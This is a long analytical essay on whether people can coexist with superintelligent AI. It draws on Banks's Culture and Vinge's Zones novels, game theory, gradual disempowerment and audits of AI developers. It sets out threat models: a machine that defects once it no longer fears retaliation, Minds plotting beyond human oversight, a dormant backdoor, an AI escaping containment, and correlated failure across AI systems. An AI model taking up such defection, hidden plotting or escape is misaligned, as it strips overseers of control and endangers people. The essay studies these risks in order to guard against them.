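Heath's weakest claim is that culture no longer serves a practical purpose. In a passage he quotes about the start of the war, the Culture retreats and hides while it builds warships, and it can move or abandon its Orbitals. The Idirans have frontiers and a home world to protect. The Culture's rootless way of life was a military advantage, much as Rome's institutions were. A commenter on the essay objected that every society tries to reproduce itself, so by Heath's standard they are all the Borg. Another thought that a liberal culture with few births would lose to groups like the Amish, who have many children. Someone replied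 that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' values, and a culture as contagious as Banks's might win them over.

Azad is a poor example of contagion, however, because the Azadians don't adopt the Culture's way of life and then overthrow their emperor. In a footnote, Heath treats the empire as an extreme case of a society whose culture and institutions depend on each other, so that one defeat in the game can bring down everything. This explains why Azad was fragile, but not why the Culture could run such an experiment on it with so little fear.

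### When cooperation pays

Game theory supports Amodei's claim better than the novel does. The prisoner's dilemma is a model in which cooperation can benefit even selfish players. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (take advantage of the other) without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
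|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the players meet again and again, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Let *d* be the value of the next round compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next time is worth 8 now. It could be below 1 because the players are impatient or because there may not be a next round. A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round, while one who cheats gets 5 once and then 1 every round:

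Cooperating: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

Cheating: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when *d* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9. At *d* = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so cooperation breaks down.

In this model, generosity wins only if it has limits. Against someone who always cooperates, a cheat gets 5 every round and has no reason to stop. Repeating the game makes a decent outcome possible but doesn't create a tendency towards one. Even players who are patient and ready to punish may never start cooperating. If each expects the other to defect for ever, neither gains by cooperating first, and both can keep getting 1 every round.

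The result also assumes that the players can hurt each other. In the standard game, a player who cheats gets 1 per round instead of 3 once the other retaliates. If one side is so strong that retaliation barely affects it, and it still gets *p* per round after cheating, cooperation requires *d* to be at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − *p*).

| Stronger side's payoff per round after retaliation | Lowest *d* at which it cooperates |
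|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | None |

In the last row, the stronger side loses nothing by cheating, so no amount of patience will make it cooperate. The weaker side still has a strong reason to cooperate, because the stronger side can hurt it badly.

The Culture's relationship with Azad was close to the case in the last row. The Culture could threaten the emperor with conquest on the eve of the final, and it hardly needed to pay attention when the empire fell. The newspaper Morning Star describes "superior" beings who toy with Azad's civilisation at no risk to themselves, and credits Banks with making readers sympathise with the Azadians' outrage. Horová, however, thinks the secrecy around the mission suggests the empire was a potential threat. If so, the threat can't have been immediate, because a society that feared retaliation would hardly have provoked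 the emperor like this. The two sides weren't building a long relationship either, since the Culture planned to bring the regime down.

On the board, Gurgeh and Nicosar played under the same rules, and either could punish the other's mistakes. When Nicosar abandoned the rules, the drone's hidden military equipment decided the outcome. Amodei draws his lesson from the contest between equals, but the Culture had arranged that contest from a position of overwhelming strength.

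The Culture's restraint must therefore have had some motive other than fear. According to the Wrong Questions review, the Culture did not invade because an invasion would have killed many people, left the survivors hating their conquerors, and made the Culture a colonial power. These reasons matter only to a society that cares what happens to the Azadians and what it becomes itself. That care had limits, though. Horová asks whether the intervention really benefited the Azadians, given that the Culture "didn't even bother" to see it through.

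### Dealing with a stronger machine

People dealing with a superintelligent machine could find themselves in Azad's position. Equals in a repeated game benefit from cooperating, but the machine would get no such benefit if people could neither harm it nor offer it anything it couldn't get without them.

They might have some protection for a while, because a machine that needs people to run its power stations or make its chips has something to lose if they stop. The table suggests how this protection could fade. Suppose the machine values the next round at 0.7 of the present one. It cooperates if retaliation would leave it with 2 or less per round. If it becomes more self-sufficient, so that retaliation leaves it with 2.5, it does better by cheating. Its aims and patience haven't changed, so people who had judged it by its good record would get no warning.

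Several machines of similar strength would have reason to cooperate with one another. Their cooperation would help people only if some of the machines were willing to punish the others for harming people. Otherwise, the machines could cooperate at people's expense.

The tendency Amodei describes is most plausible among people, who are roughly equal in strength and usually have to deal with one another again. It may also depend partly on rulers needing soldiers and taxpayers. If so, AI that replaces both could weaken the tendency he hopes it will speed up.

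A stronger machine would not necessarily exploit people. The payoffs assume a player that cares only about its own score. Suppose the machine values each point for people as *w* points for itself. If people cooperate, it gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when *w* is above two-thirds. If people defect, it gets 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so *w* only has to be above a quarter. A machine with *w* above two-thirds would therefore cooperate even in a single round, with no threat of punishment. These fractions depend on the invented payoffs, but any player that gives enough weight to the other's interests will behave this way. Banks imagined the Minds as players of this kind, but Gurgeh's victory gives no reason to expect that real machines would be.

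## The objection that people in the Culture are pets

Critics object that anyone who depends on the care of a much stronger being is a pet, even if the Minds care about people as much as Banks imagined. Banks used the word himself in his 1994 essay, where he wrote that starships don't need humans or drones to run them, so both rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites" on board. Drones are about as intelligent as people, so the remark concerns the gap between Minds and everyone else, including other machines.

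### Comfortable and powerless

Banks opened the series with a main character who hates the Culture. Horza, in *Consider Phlebas*, is a shape-changing mercenary who fights for the Idirans, although he doesn't believe in their god and dislikes their harsh expansion. He thinks machines rule the Culture and that its people are spiritually empty and at an evolutionary dead end. The Idirans send him to capture a Mind hiding on a remote planet. He arrives to find that Idiran soldiers have killed everyone of his species stationed there, because nobody had told the soldiers they were allies. He later dies of injuries from chasing one of these soldiers. The Mind gets home, becomes a starship and takes his name.

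The story undermines Horza's choice of allies, who give him no more say than the Minds would. It weakens his complaint less, because the complaint doesn't depend on the Minds doing anything wrong. A society could feed, heal and amuse everyone perfectly and still leave them nothing important to decide.

Alan Jacobs, the critic in The New Atlantis, worried about the source of the citizens' contentment. A Mind controls every function of its ship or Orbital and monitors the inhabitants to keep them content. People can tell it to stop listening, and it apparently does, at least for a while. Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. Dogs are happy with their owners partly because breeders selected the ones that were. Similarly, if the Minds influence what people want, people's happiness is weak evidence that they would have chosen this life.

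Jacobs found a hint of this in *Look to Windward*. Contact secretly supports a movement against the rigid caste system of the Chelgrians, a species descended from predators. This leads to a civil war that kills billions, and the Culture has to admit its part. Jacobs asked why such wise Minds didn't see it coming. He thought that, unless Banks was being careless, the Minds must be good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at predicting anyone else. On this reading, much of the Minds' apparent wisdom at home is control. Familiarity could be a more innocent explanation, since the Minds have watched their own citizens for thousands of years and the Chelgrians for far less time.

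Jacobs also compared Special Circumstances to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", who must be kept miserable in a locked closet for the city to be happy. The Culture's citizens live in comfort while their agents manipulate, and sometimes kill, people elsewhere. He concluded that a society with no struggles of its own will always need to find some outside.

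In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a blog post also published on LessWrong, BorisTheBrave deliberately reads the novels against their author's intentions. The post's main evidence is that the citizens are suspiciously alike. Gurgeh is considered odd because he is competitive and bored, yet he shares nearly all the Culture's values, and people like him are common on Earth. The Culture has almost four thousand times Earth's population, from several species, so it should contain much stranger people. BorisTheBrave suspects that the Minds prevent this, either with very subtle propaganda or, more probably, by altering people's genes.

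The birth rate is the best example. By convention each person in the Culture has one child, and the population grows slowly. But anyone who wanted an army of clones could presumably raise one. Suppose a million people decided to have large families, and their numbers doubled every fifty years:

30 trillion ÷ 1 million = 30 million, or about 25 doublings

25 doublings × 50 years = 1,250 years

Within 1,250 years this group would be as large as the whole present Culture, which is about nine thousand years old. Either no group kept up the habit for long, or something stopped it. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* favours the second explanation.

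A third explanation is that Banks left out clone armies because he wanted a stable setting. BorisTheBrave rules out such explanations by treating the books as reports from a real place. The resulting reading is entertaining, but it is poor evidence of what Banks's Minds secretly do. It does raise a problem for any real society with unlimited resources, which would have to limit some people's choices or trust that nobody will abuse them.

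The post also dismisses Special Circumstances as a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents more capable than any human it employs. If so, even the people who seem to do the Culture's most important work do it because the Minds let them, which would fit the way the Minds steered Gurgeh.

People in the Culture differ from pets in some ways. They understand their situation and can argue about it. Some can even become more like the Minds, an option no dog has with its owner. Banks described eras in which many people connected themselves closely to machines, and mentioned that some have their personalities copied into AIs when they die. But a Mind could still decide to stop being kind, as a dog's owner can.

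### Safeguards the Minds could withdraw

The Culture's citizens can vote and have a right to leave, and its many Minds watch one another. These three safeguards work while the Minds want them to. The harder test is how well each would protect people if the Minds' attitude changed.

A Hub that no longer wanted to obey referendums could mislead the voters or ignore the result. Banks wrote that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short". This stops any one person from becoming a tyrant, but it also leaves nobody with enough power to force a Hub to obey.

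On Earth, a vote has some force even when rulers dislike the result, because officials, soldiers and taxpayers can stop cooperating. Passengers can't usefully strike aboard a ship that doesn't need them. A vote would still help discontented citizens organise by showing them how many others agreed, but they would have nothing to threaten the Minds with.

Leaving the Culture requires transport, and Contact can follow even a private ship anywhere. The Peace faction, which broke away before the Idiran war, shows that leaving can work on a large scale. But its ships and habitats had their own Minds, and the majority accepted the split. Nobody in the Culture has shown that people could leave if every Mind wanted them to stay. People who did leave could go to one of the few dozen other major spacefaring civilisations in Banks's galaxy, whereas people on an Earth run by a single group of AIs would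 have nowhere else to go.

In practice, then, someone whose own Hub turned hostile would need another Mind to help. In *Excession* (1996), Banks showed what Minds do when they disagree. A black sphere that seems to be older than the universe appears near Culture space, and an informal group of Minds takes charge of the response. Some of them are also conspiring against the Affront, a species that is systematically cruel to its subjects and its own females. They manipulate the Affront into stealing a fleet of stored Culture warships, to give the Culture an excuse for war. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's observation that the main plot "is played out over [the human characters'] heads by the Minds".

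A vote on going to war, like the one before the Idiran war, is worth much less if a few Minds can arrange the provocation beforehand. The example is more troubling because the conspirators want to end terrible cruelty, and people are supposed to be able to trust Minds with decent motives. The novel also includes a Mind that reads people's thoughts without permission. Other Minds give it an obscene nickname but don't stop it.

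BorisTheBrave points out that the Minds destroy the rare one that goes badly wrong, and infers that they keep order through strength and surveillance because they can't reliably detect bad intentions in advance. This would protect people from a single rogue Mind, but not from a change that the Minds shared.

Whether Minds change independently or together can make a very large difference to the chance that they all turn against people. Suppose each of ten Minds has a 1% chance of turning in a given century (an invented figure). If they change independently, the chance that all ten turn is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. Now add a 0.1% chance of something that turns all of them at once, such as a hidden flaw in a common design or an argument they all find convincing. The chance that all ten turn is then at least one in a thousand, and adding more Minds of the same kind does not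 reduce that shared risk. The Culture's Minds have a good deal in common. Banks wrote that other AIs designed nearly all of the Culture's AIs, within the same broad parameters.

### The right to refuse

Defenders of the Culture reply that depending on a benevolent power is not domination if people can refuse what it offers. Someone whose life depended on a game of chess would be sensible to let a computer choose the moves, and would be no less free. The Culture's citizens can turn down medical treatment, ignore a Mind's advice or move to another Orbital.

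The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter standard in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, and has to hope that the master stays kind.

The chess example supports Pettit more than it supports the defenders. The player can overrule the computer, or turn it off and play worse without it, but nobody in the Culture can do that to a Hub. A right to refuse protects people only if it would still work if the stronger party wanted to ignore it. The Culture's citizens can refuse a Mind only if that Mind, or another one, respects their answer.

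Pettit's standard may be too strict to help much, however. Hardly any arrangement could give people power over beings so much more intelligent than they are, so he would have to count nearly every society with free superintelligences as domination. The standard alone would not distinguish the Culture from a prison camp, even though people in the Culture can say no and the Minds listen. The defenders are therefore right that the Minds don't treat people as pets, but the critics are still right that people have no more security than pets do. The less certain anyone can be that the Minds will never change, the more that lack of security matters.

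Banks could have made his citizens more secure without changing the rest of his world. Unconscious machines like those in the Culture's factories, controlled only by people, could run a habitat's air, food and power. The inhabitants would still lose a fight with a Mind, but they could survive if it stopped caring about them, and it would have to attack them openly to force them to do anything.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

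Rulers and employers today need people, which gives people some protection that the Culture's citizens lack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this protection without any machine rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument starts from the two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interests. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and they also influence them simply by being necessary. An economy or state that runs on human work and thought can't neglect people completely without harming itself. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

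In the economy, wages connect the two. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody pays for the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to paying for labour. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and decisions will lose business to firms that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to use machines.

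People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. Output then grows to 1,000, while people's spending doubles to 140. They can buy twice as much, but the share of the economy they direct falls from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment is almost free.

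States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped give ordinary people schools and political rights. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to its citizens. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and it could detect an uprising before it began. A revolt like the one Banks imagined might then never succeed. Elections could continue, with AI systems advising the politicians, drafting the laws and explaining what the laws mean.

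The third part of the argument concerns culture in the ordinary sense of beliefs, customs and art. A belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation even if no people held it. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions were then enough to make an unrelated model behave like Sydney.

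The usual hope is that one institution can correct another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would replace the lost wages but make people depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend some of the profits on influencing voters and governments.

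The Culture is roughly where this process would end if everything went well. Its Minds don't need people's work, taxes or obedience, so they look after people only because they want to. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the version that goes badly to cattle on an industrial farm, in the care of systems they neither understand nor influence.

The process could begin before machines can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that workers will first face competition from people who work with AI assistants. These human-AI teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well than unaided work would. Conversations with chatbots can't test this prediction on their own, because it is about competition between workers.

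### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the gradual disempowerment argument underestimates the power of property. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, their output becomes income for human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition among machines that are easy to copy should keep those wages low, and governments can tax whatever is left. Human owners would still decide what the economy produces, although there might be very few of them.

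The same author doubts that all humans could lose control of the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AIs were aligned, they would have truthful, superintelligent advisers who could warn them before they lost power. They would have every reason to agree to stop, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

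This reply is most convincing for the few dozen people. The author thinks they would probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could keep one another cooperating. Everyone else would have no way to punish anyone, and the author accepts that most people could lose their influence. The objection would still apply to them, and the main difference would be who is in charge.

Whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment also depends on what "aligned" means. In one common sense, an AI is aligned if it does exactly what its developer or owner wants. Such an AI could still help its owner replace staff, lobby against regulation and ignore the public. To prevent disempowerment, AIs would have to serve people who had no power over them.

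In the notes, the author also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and the author thinks it might be a grave mistake to keep control from aligned AI that could do better. This is essentially the defence of the Culture, and it has the same weakness. People would have to judge the AI correctly when they handed over control, and it would have to stay trustworthy after they could no longer take control back.

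A slow problem may at least be easier to solve than a sudden one, because people could study it as it developed, with AI to help them. This argument is reasonable for the early stages, but less so later, because the problem weakens the votes, strikes and public debates that people would use to correct it. The notes also describe a scenario in which people could miss their chance. About twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still want to hear the truth, but their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

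Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind show society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. He adds that people respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause political upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, as distinct from the technological singularity.

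Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answered that economic pressure would also change politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this leaves opponents very little to do. His objection makes the timing of resistance important, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. A backlash that would succeed early on could fail twenty years later. A backlash might also lead to a conflict over AI that pushes governments to adopt it faster.

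### Who can end the checks on AI developers

In late 2026, AI developers still need staff, customers, chips and electricity. Other people control much of this, so a government would have ways to restrain a developer. The more direct checks are pauses in development, outside evaluators and audits. Each can be tested in the same way as the Culture's votes, by asking whether it would still work if the developer no longer wanted it to.

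A pause that a company imposes on itself fails this test. The company decides which problems are serious enough, which work to stop and when to start again. Such a pause may be sincere and expensive, and it may prevent harm, but it gives outsiders no control. Guests on a Culture starship are in a similar position when they request a detour, because the ship decides whether to agree.

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to mention. But if they work by invitation, the company chooses what to show them and can end the arrangement. Evaluators who rely on the company for access or income also have a reason to be tactful. Evaluators are in a stronger position if they can publish without the company's approval, because getting rid of them would then damage its reputation somewhat.

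Audits depend on a company's goodwill if it can choose the auditor, decide what the audit covers and ignore the findings, but much less if a law requires them and somebody else appoints the auditor. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might still hide something or leave the European market, but it has no right to cancel the evaluation.

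Rival developers watch one another somewhat as the Minds do, and they have a commercial reason to publicise each other's failures. But they also share an interest in weak regulation. If they train similar models on similar data, the models may share faults, and one company's AI could easily overlook a fault in another's.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose that governments track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, require human oversight of critical ones, and tax the revenue AI generates. They suggest that people could have AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a reason to evade any limit that costs them money, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. Human overseers might also come to need AI to understand what they oversee.

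Legal checks do not depend on the developer's goodwill, but governments must be willing to enforce them. Voters can demand enforcement most effectively while governments still need their work and taxes, so rules meant to last are easier to establish now than after that need has gone.

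## A Fire Upon the Deep: coexistence only where machine intelligence is limited

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the physics of the Zones confines the most powerful minds to the outer edge of the galaxy, so no government needs to enforce a limit on superintelligence. Vinge invented the Zones to make a story possible, but he also believed that superintelligence on Earth would end the human era. Together with his 1993 essay on the Singularity, the novel suggests that coexistence depends on such a limit.

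### Four zones and what each permits

The table lists the four Zones of Thought from the centre of the galaxy outwards.

| Zone | Minds it permits | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Only the simplest | Crews who stray in can no longer think well enough to fly out |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human intelligence, but no conscious machines | Slower than light |
| Beyond | Conscious machines, some cleverer than people | Faster than light |
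| Transcend | Powers, which are superintelligent beings | Unknown to anyone below |

A ship's computers gradually get worse as it descends from the Beyond, while the crew's brains are less affected. The boundaries between zones also shift, so ships that work near the Slow Zone often carry a slower backup engine and equipment for freezing the crew, who might need several lifetimes to get home if the Slow Zone engulfs them.

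A civilisation in the Beyond can go through its own Singularity and become a Power. It then moves to the Transcend, and its former neighbours can no longer understand what it does. One character compares the lower zones to a deep ocean. The superior creatures at the surface sometimes fish or poison the upper waters, but they can't effectively reach anyone far below.

Vinge liked both science fiction that respects known science and stories that cover whole galaxies and ages, but he told Strange Horizons in 2003 that these tastes had come into conflict. He expected superhuman minds to arrive before anyone could build an interplanetary empire, let alone a galactic one, so a realistic story about such an empire would concern beings that neither he nor his readers could understand. A writer could avoid this problem with a disaster that set technology back, or with the Zones, which he called "a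 very tunable restriction on progress". He had already tried another solution in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters are trapped in a stasis field during the Singularity and come out into a different world, as *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) explains.

*A Finite Future* (2011), a review of the novel's prequel, calls the Singularity "completely kooky" but credits Vinge's belief in it with producing a wonderful setting, much as strict verse forms help poets. Vinge himself described the Zones as "just a fiction to make these stories possible" (McCauley, 2009, *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*).

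The Zones are therefore no evidence that people can coexist with machine intelligence only where it is limited. They do show how seriously Vinge took his own forecast, since a writer who expected people to matter after the Singularity could have written about them. But a future can be impossible to describe and still be pleasant to live in, just as many dogs live well with owners whose jobs they can't understand.

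Vinge's distinction between minds that are merely faster and minds that are better in kind may explain how Banks also managed to write about superintelligent machines for twenty-five years. The Minds in *Excession* plot and bicker in messages that any reader can follow, so they resemble very fast, very well-informed people. Vinge would probably have said that Banks had left out the hard part, which is portraying minds that are better in kind.

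### How the Blight wakes and what stops it

Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation near the top of the Beyond, find an ancient archive just inside the Transcend and set up a laboratory there to study it. They expect to isolate whatever they find and switch it off if it proves dangerous. The archive contains the Blight, which has slept for five billion years, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. It gradually takes control of the laboratory, and the researchers notice too late. Two other artificial minds, created in a similar way, plot to help the humans. Two ships flee, and the Blight destroys one. The other carries a family, many frozen children and a device called the Countermeasure to a planet at the bottom of the Beyond.

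Vinge recalled in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that in the first draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He abandoned this version because the plot around it was weak, but the change also made the danger more general. In the finished novel, the disaster no longer depends on desperation, since researchers with a promising discovery cause it by being too confident in their precautions.

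The Blight takes over Straumli Realm and spreads through ordinary communication links. It captures whoever holds authority on a world and offers some rewards for obedience, but sacrifices whole civilisations when that brings it more power. Rumours circulate on the Net, the Beyond's version of Usenet, that the Blight spreads through humans. Fanatics who believe this destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond.

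A Power called Old One reconstructs a human, Pham Nuwen, from the wreckage of a spaceship to serve as its agent. Pham can't tell whether his memories are real. The Blight then attacks Relay, the communications centre where Pham is staying, and kills Old One. As it dies, Old One forces so much information into Pham's mind that he nearly dies too.

Pham escapes with Ravna Bergsndot, a human who works at Relay, on a ship that belongs to two Skroderiders. krpalmer's *From the Bookshelf* describes Skroderiders as plant-like beings who sit in wheeled carts that supply their short-term memory. On the way to rescue the children, the crew learns that the Blight can take control of any Skroderider. According to TV Tropes, the Blight raised the species to intelligence when it was last active, billions of years ago, and built in a back door for later use. The discovery divides the crew, although neither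 Skroderider on board has betrayed anyone, and one later dies saving a child.

Pham activates the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. Neither the Blight nor the technology of thousands of civilisations in the Beyond can function there, and trillions of people die. Pham also dies, and the other humans are stuck on a planet with roughly medieval technology. SF Encyclopedia notes that in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the survivors still have to prepare the planet's inhabitants for the Blight's return.

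### What protects the people below

Distance protects the people of the Beyond much better than the character of the Powers does. Most Powers ignore everyone below them. According to a review in Strange Horizons, characters call those that turn their attention back to them with bad intentions "Perversions", a term their society would need only if it had met the problem more than once.

Old One is the friendliest Power in the story, but it builds a man to use as an instrument and fills his head with knowledge that almost kills him. It also loses to the Blight. People who rely on a kind superintelligence need it to stay kind and to be stronger than any hostile one. The Minds in Banks's novels usually meet both conditions, but people in Vinge's can't count on either.

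The Skroderiders show why a long record of good behaviour may not justify trust. They had traded peacefully for a very long time and would have passed any test of honesty, because they were honest. The fault was in equipment they depended on and could not inspect, and its designer could wait billions of years before using it. The researchers made a similar mistake with the archive, which had been harmless only while nobody ran it. In both cases, people trusted something made by a far cleverer mind because nothing had gone wrong yet.

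Societies in the Beyond run this risk all the time. Some of their most valuable devices can be made only near the top, with help from almost-conscious factories, but still work lower down. A buyer in the middle of the Beyond can check that such a device does its job, but can't check what else it can do. Avoiding the risk would mean giving up most of what makes life there comfortable.

The idea that physics keeps people safe also has a weakness, because the characters don't know whether the Zones are natural or built. The Countermeasure can move a boundary by thousands of light years, so TV Tropes suggests there may be "powers beyond powers" able to manipulate the Zones. If so, everyone below the Transcend depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the boundaries. Critics dislike the same dependence in the Culture, but here nobody knows who the protector is or whether it is still watching.

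### Trade, slavery and thinking tools

People in the Beyond buy and sell, whereas the Culture has no use for money. The Vrinimi Organization, a business that has lasted fifty thousand years, owns Relay and makes money by passing on messages. Relay sits about twenty thousand light years above the galactic plane, with a clear line of sight to 30% of the Beyond. When the Blight appears, the Organization stands to profit from the extra traffic. The Skroderiders own their ship and take on the rescue under contract.

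The Zones help explain why these economies still need prices. An Orbital can make nearly anything its inhabitants want, so they have little reason to trade with other Orbitals. In the Beyond, what a society can make depends on where it is. Worlds lower in the Beyond can't build what higher worlds can, however hard they try, so those goods remain scarce there. Good locations are also scarce, since a competitor can copy Relay's equipment but can't put a second station in the same place.

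But limiting machine intelligence would not necessarily keep people poor. In Banks's account, machines well below consciousness can do all the factory work, and such machines can exist in the Slow Zone. Earth could cap AI below superintelligence and still have very cheap goods. It would give up whatever only a superintelligence could provide, perhaps including some cures for disease.

The other novels in the series suggest two further drawbacks of a limit. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the prequel, takes place in the Slow Zone, where conscious machines are impossible. An authoritarian society called the Emergents gets round this by infecting educated people with a controlled brain disease. Victims become "Focused" and care about nothing except their speciality. They translate, analyse data and write programs, and their owners treat them much like slaves. People now give this sort of work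 to language models, so the book's assumption that machines would be too rigid for it looks dated. But the story still makes the useful point that powerful people who can't have thinking machines may try to turn other people into substitutes.

*The Children of the Sky* is about people who lose the machines they grew up with. The children from the laboratory learned to think with the help of near-superhuman AI. After the Countermeasure, their ship's computer is only about as capable as computers on Earth in the early 2020s, and to them it feels like a pocket calculator. They consider programming by hand work for small children and idiots. When one of them needs a cure, they are surprised that nobody can just ask for it. Eventually they rebel, largely because they want their thinking tools back whatever the danger.

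Anyone who now uses an AI assistant for most of their writing or programming can sympathise with them. Their rebellion is a reason to doubt that a limit on machine intelligence would last in a society already used to more of it, even if everyone remembered the reason for the limit.

### The routes in Vinge's essay

Vinge's 1993 essay considers the same problem in a universe without Zones. It describes four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a conscious, superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.

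Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if governments were in "deadly fear" of the result. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Frank Herbert's *Dune* had imagined a ban on thinking machines, but Vinge didn't believe one would hold.

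Confinement seemed no better to Vinge. In his example, a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers. If a jailer takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one, and three weeks of imprisonment would feel like more than 57,000 years. The Straumli researchers had no chance against the Blight for much the same reason.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible but might not be the most frightening outcome. He thought even a superhuman mind would have uses for components of roughly human ability, some of which might resemble people unhealthily devoted to one task. He wrote this six years before publishing his novel about the Focused, who are similar to these components.

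Vinge also imagined a happy version, in which a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities could satisfy that person's every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. He wrote that a universe of such servants would be full of "benevolent gods", though he might wish to become one of them. That universe closely resembles the Culture. Vinge called it a wonderful dream, but his objection to built-in rules applied to it too.

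### Amplified people and rules for unequal minds

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, so he looked for ways to influence how it began, much as someone starting an avalanche has some choice about the first push. He preferred to start with intelligence amplification, which uses technology to make people themselves more capable. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, software that would let groups think together, and decision systems that take guidance from users as well as give them answers. He thought direct links to the brain were further off, but that even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients.

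Vinge had been interested in amplified intelligence since the 1960s. It was the subject of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, and he later told Lightspeed that this path was "in many ways" the most attractive. The essay argues that building on human intelligence should be easier than starting from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems. Amplification would also let humans take part in whatever came next.

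Vinge had hoped to show that this route was safer but admitted that he couldn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an amplified human. This concession is important because anyone who distrusts machines for their unknown motives has to compare them with people, whose motives are known and often bad.

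People have since tried mixed teams in chess. Garry Kasparov played the first prominent such match in 1998, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. If other kinds of work go the same way, combining people with separate machines would keep people involved only for a while. Changing the brain itself might keep them involved for longer, but it is much harder and makes the problem of the elite more serious.

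Vinge's last hope was that very unequal minds might share some rules of conduct. He remembered I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which everyone treats their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge found it attractive, but said most of his friends didn't believe it because the benefit to the stronger party is hard to identify.

One possible benefit is insurance. Suppose a machine gains *g* by exploiting people. Suppose also that there is a probability *p* that it will one day meet a stronger mind that treats it as it treated them, which would cost it *L*. Then even a selfish machine does better to be kind when

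*p* × *L* > *g*

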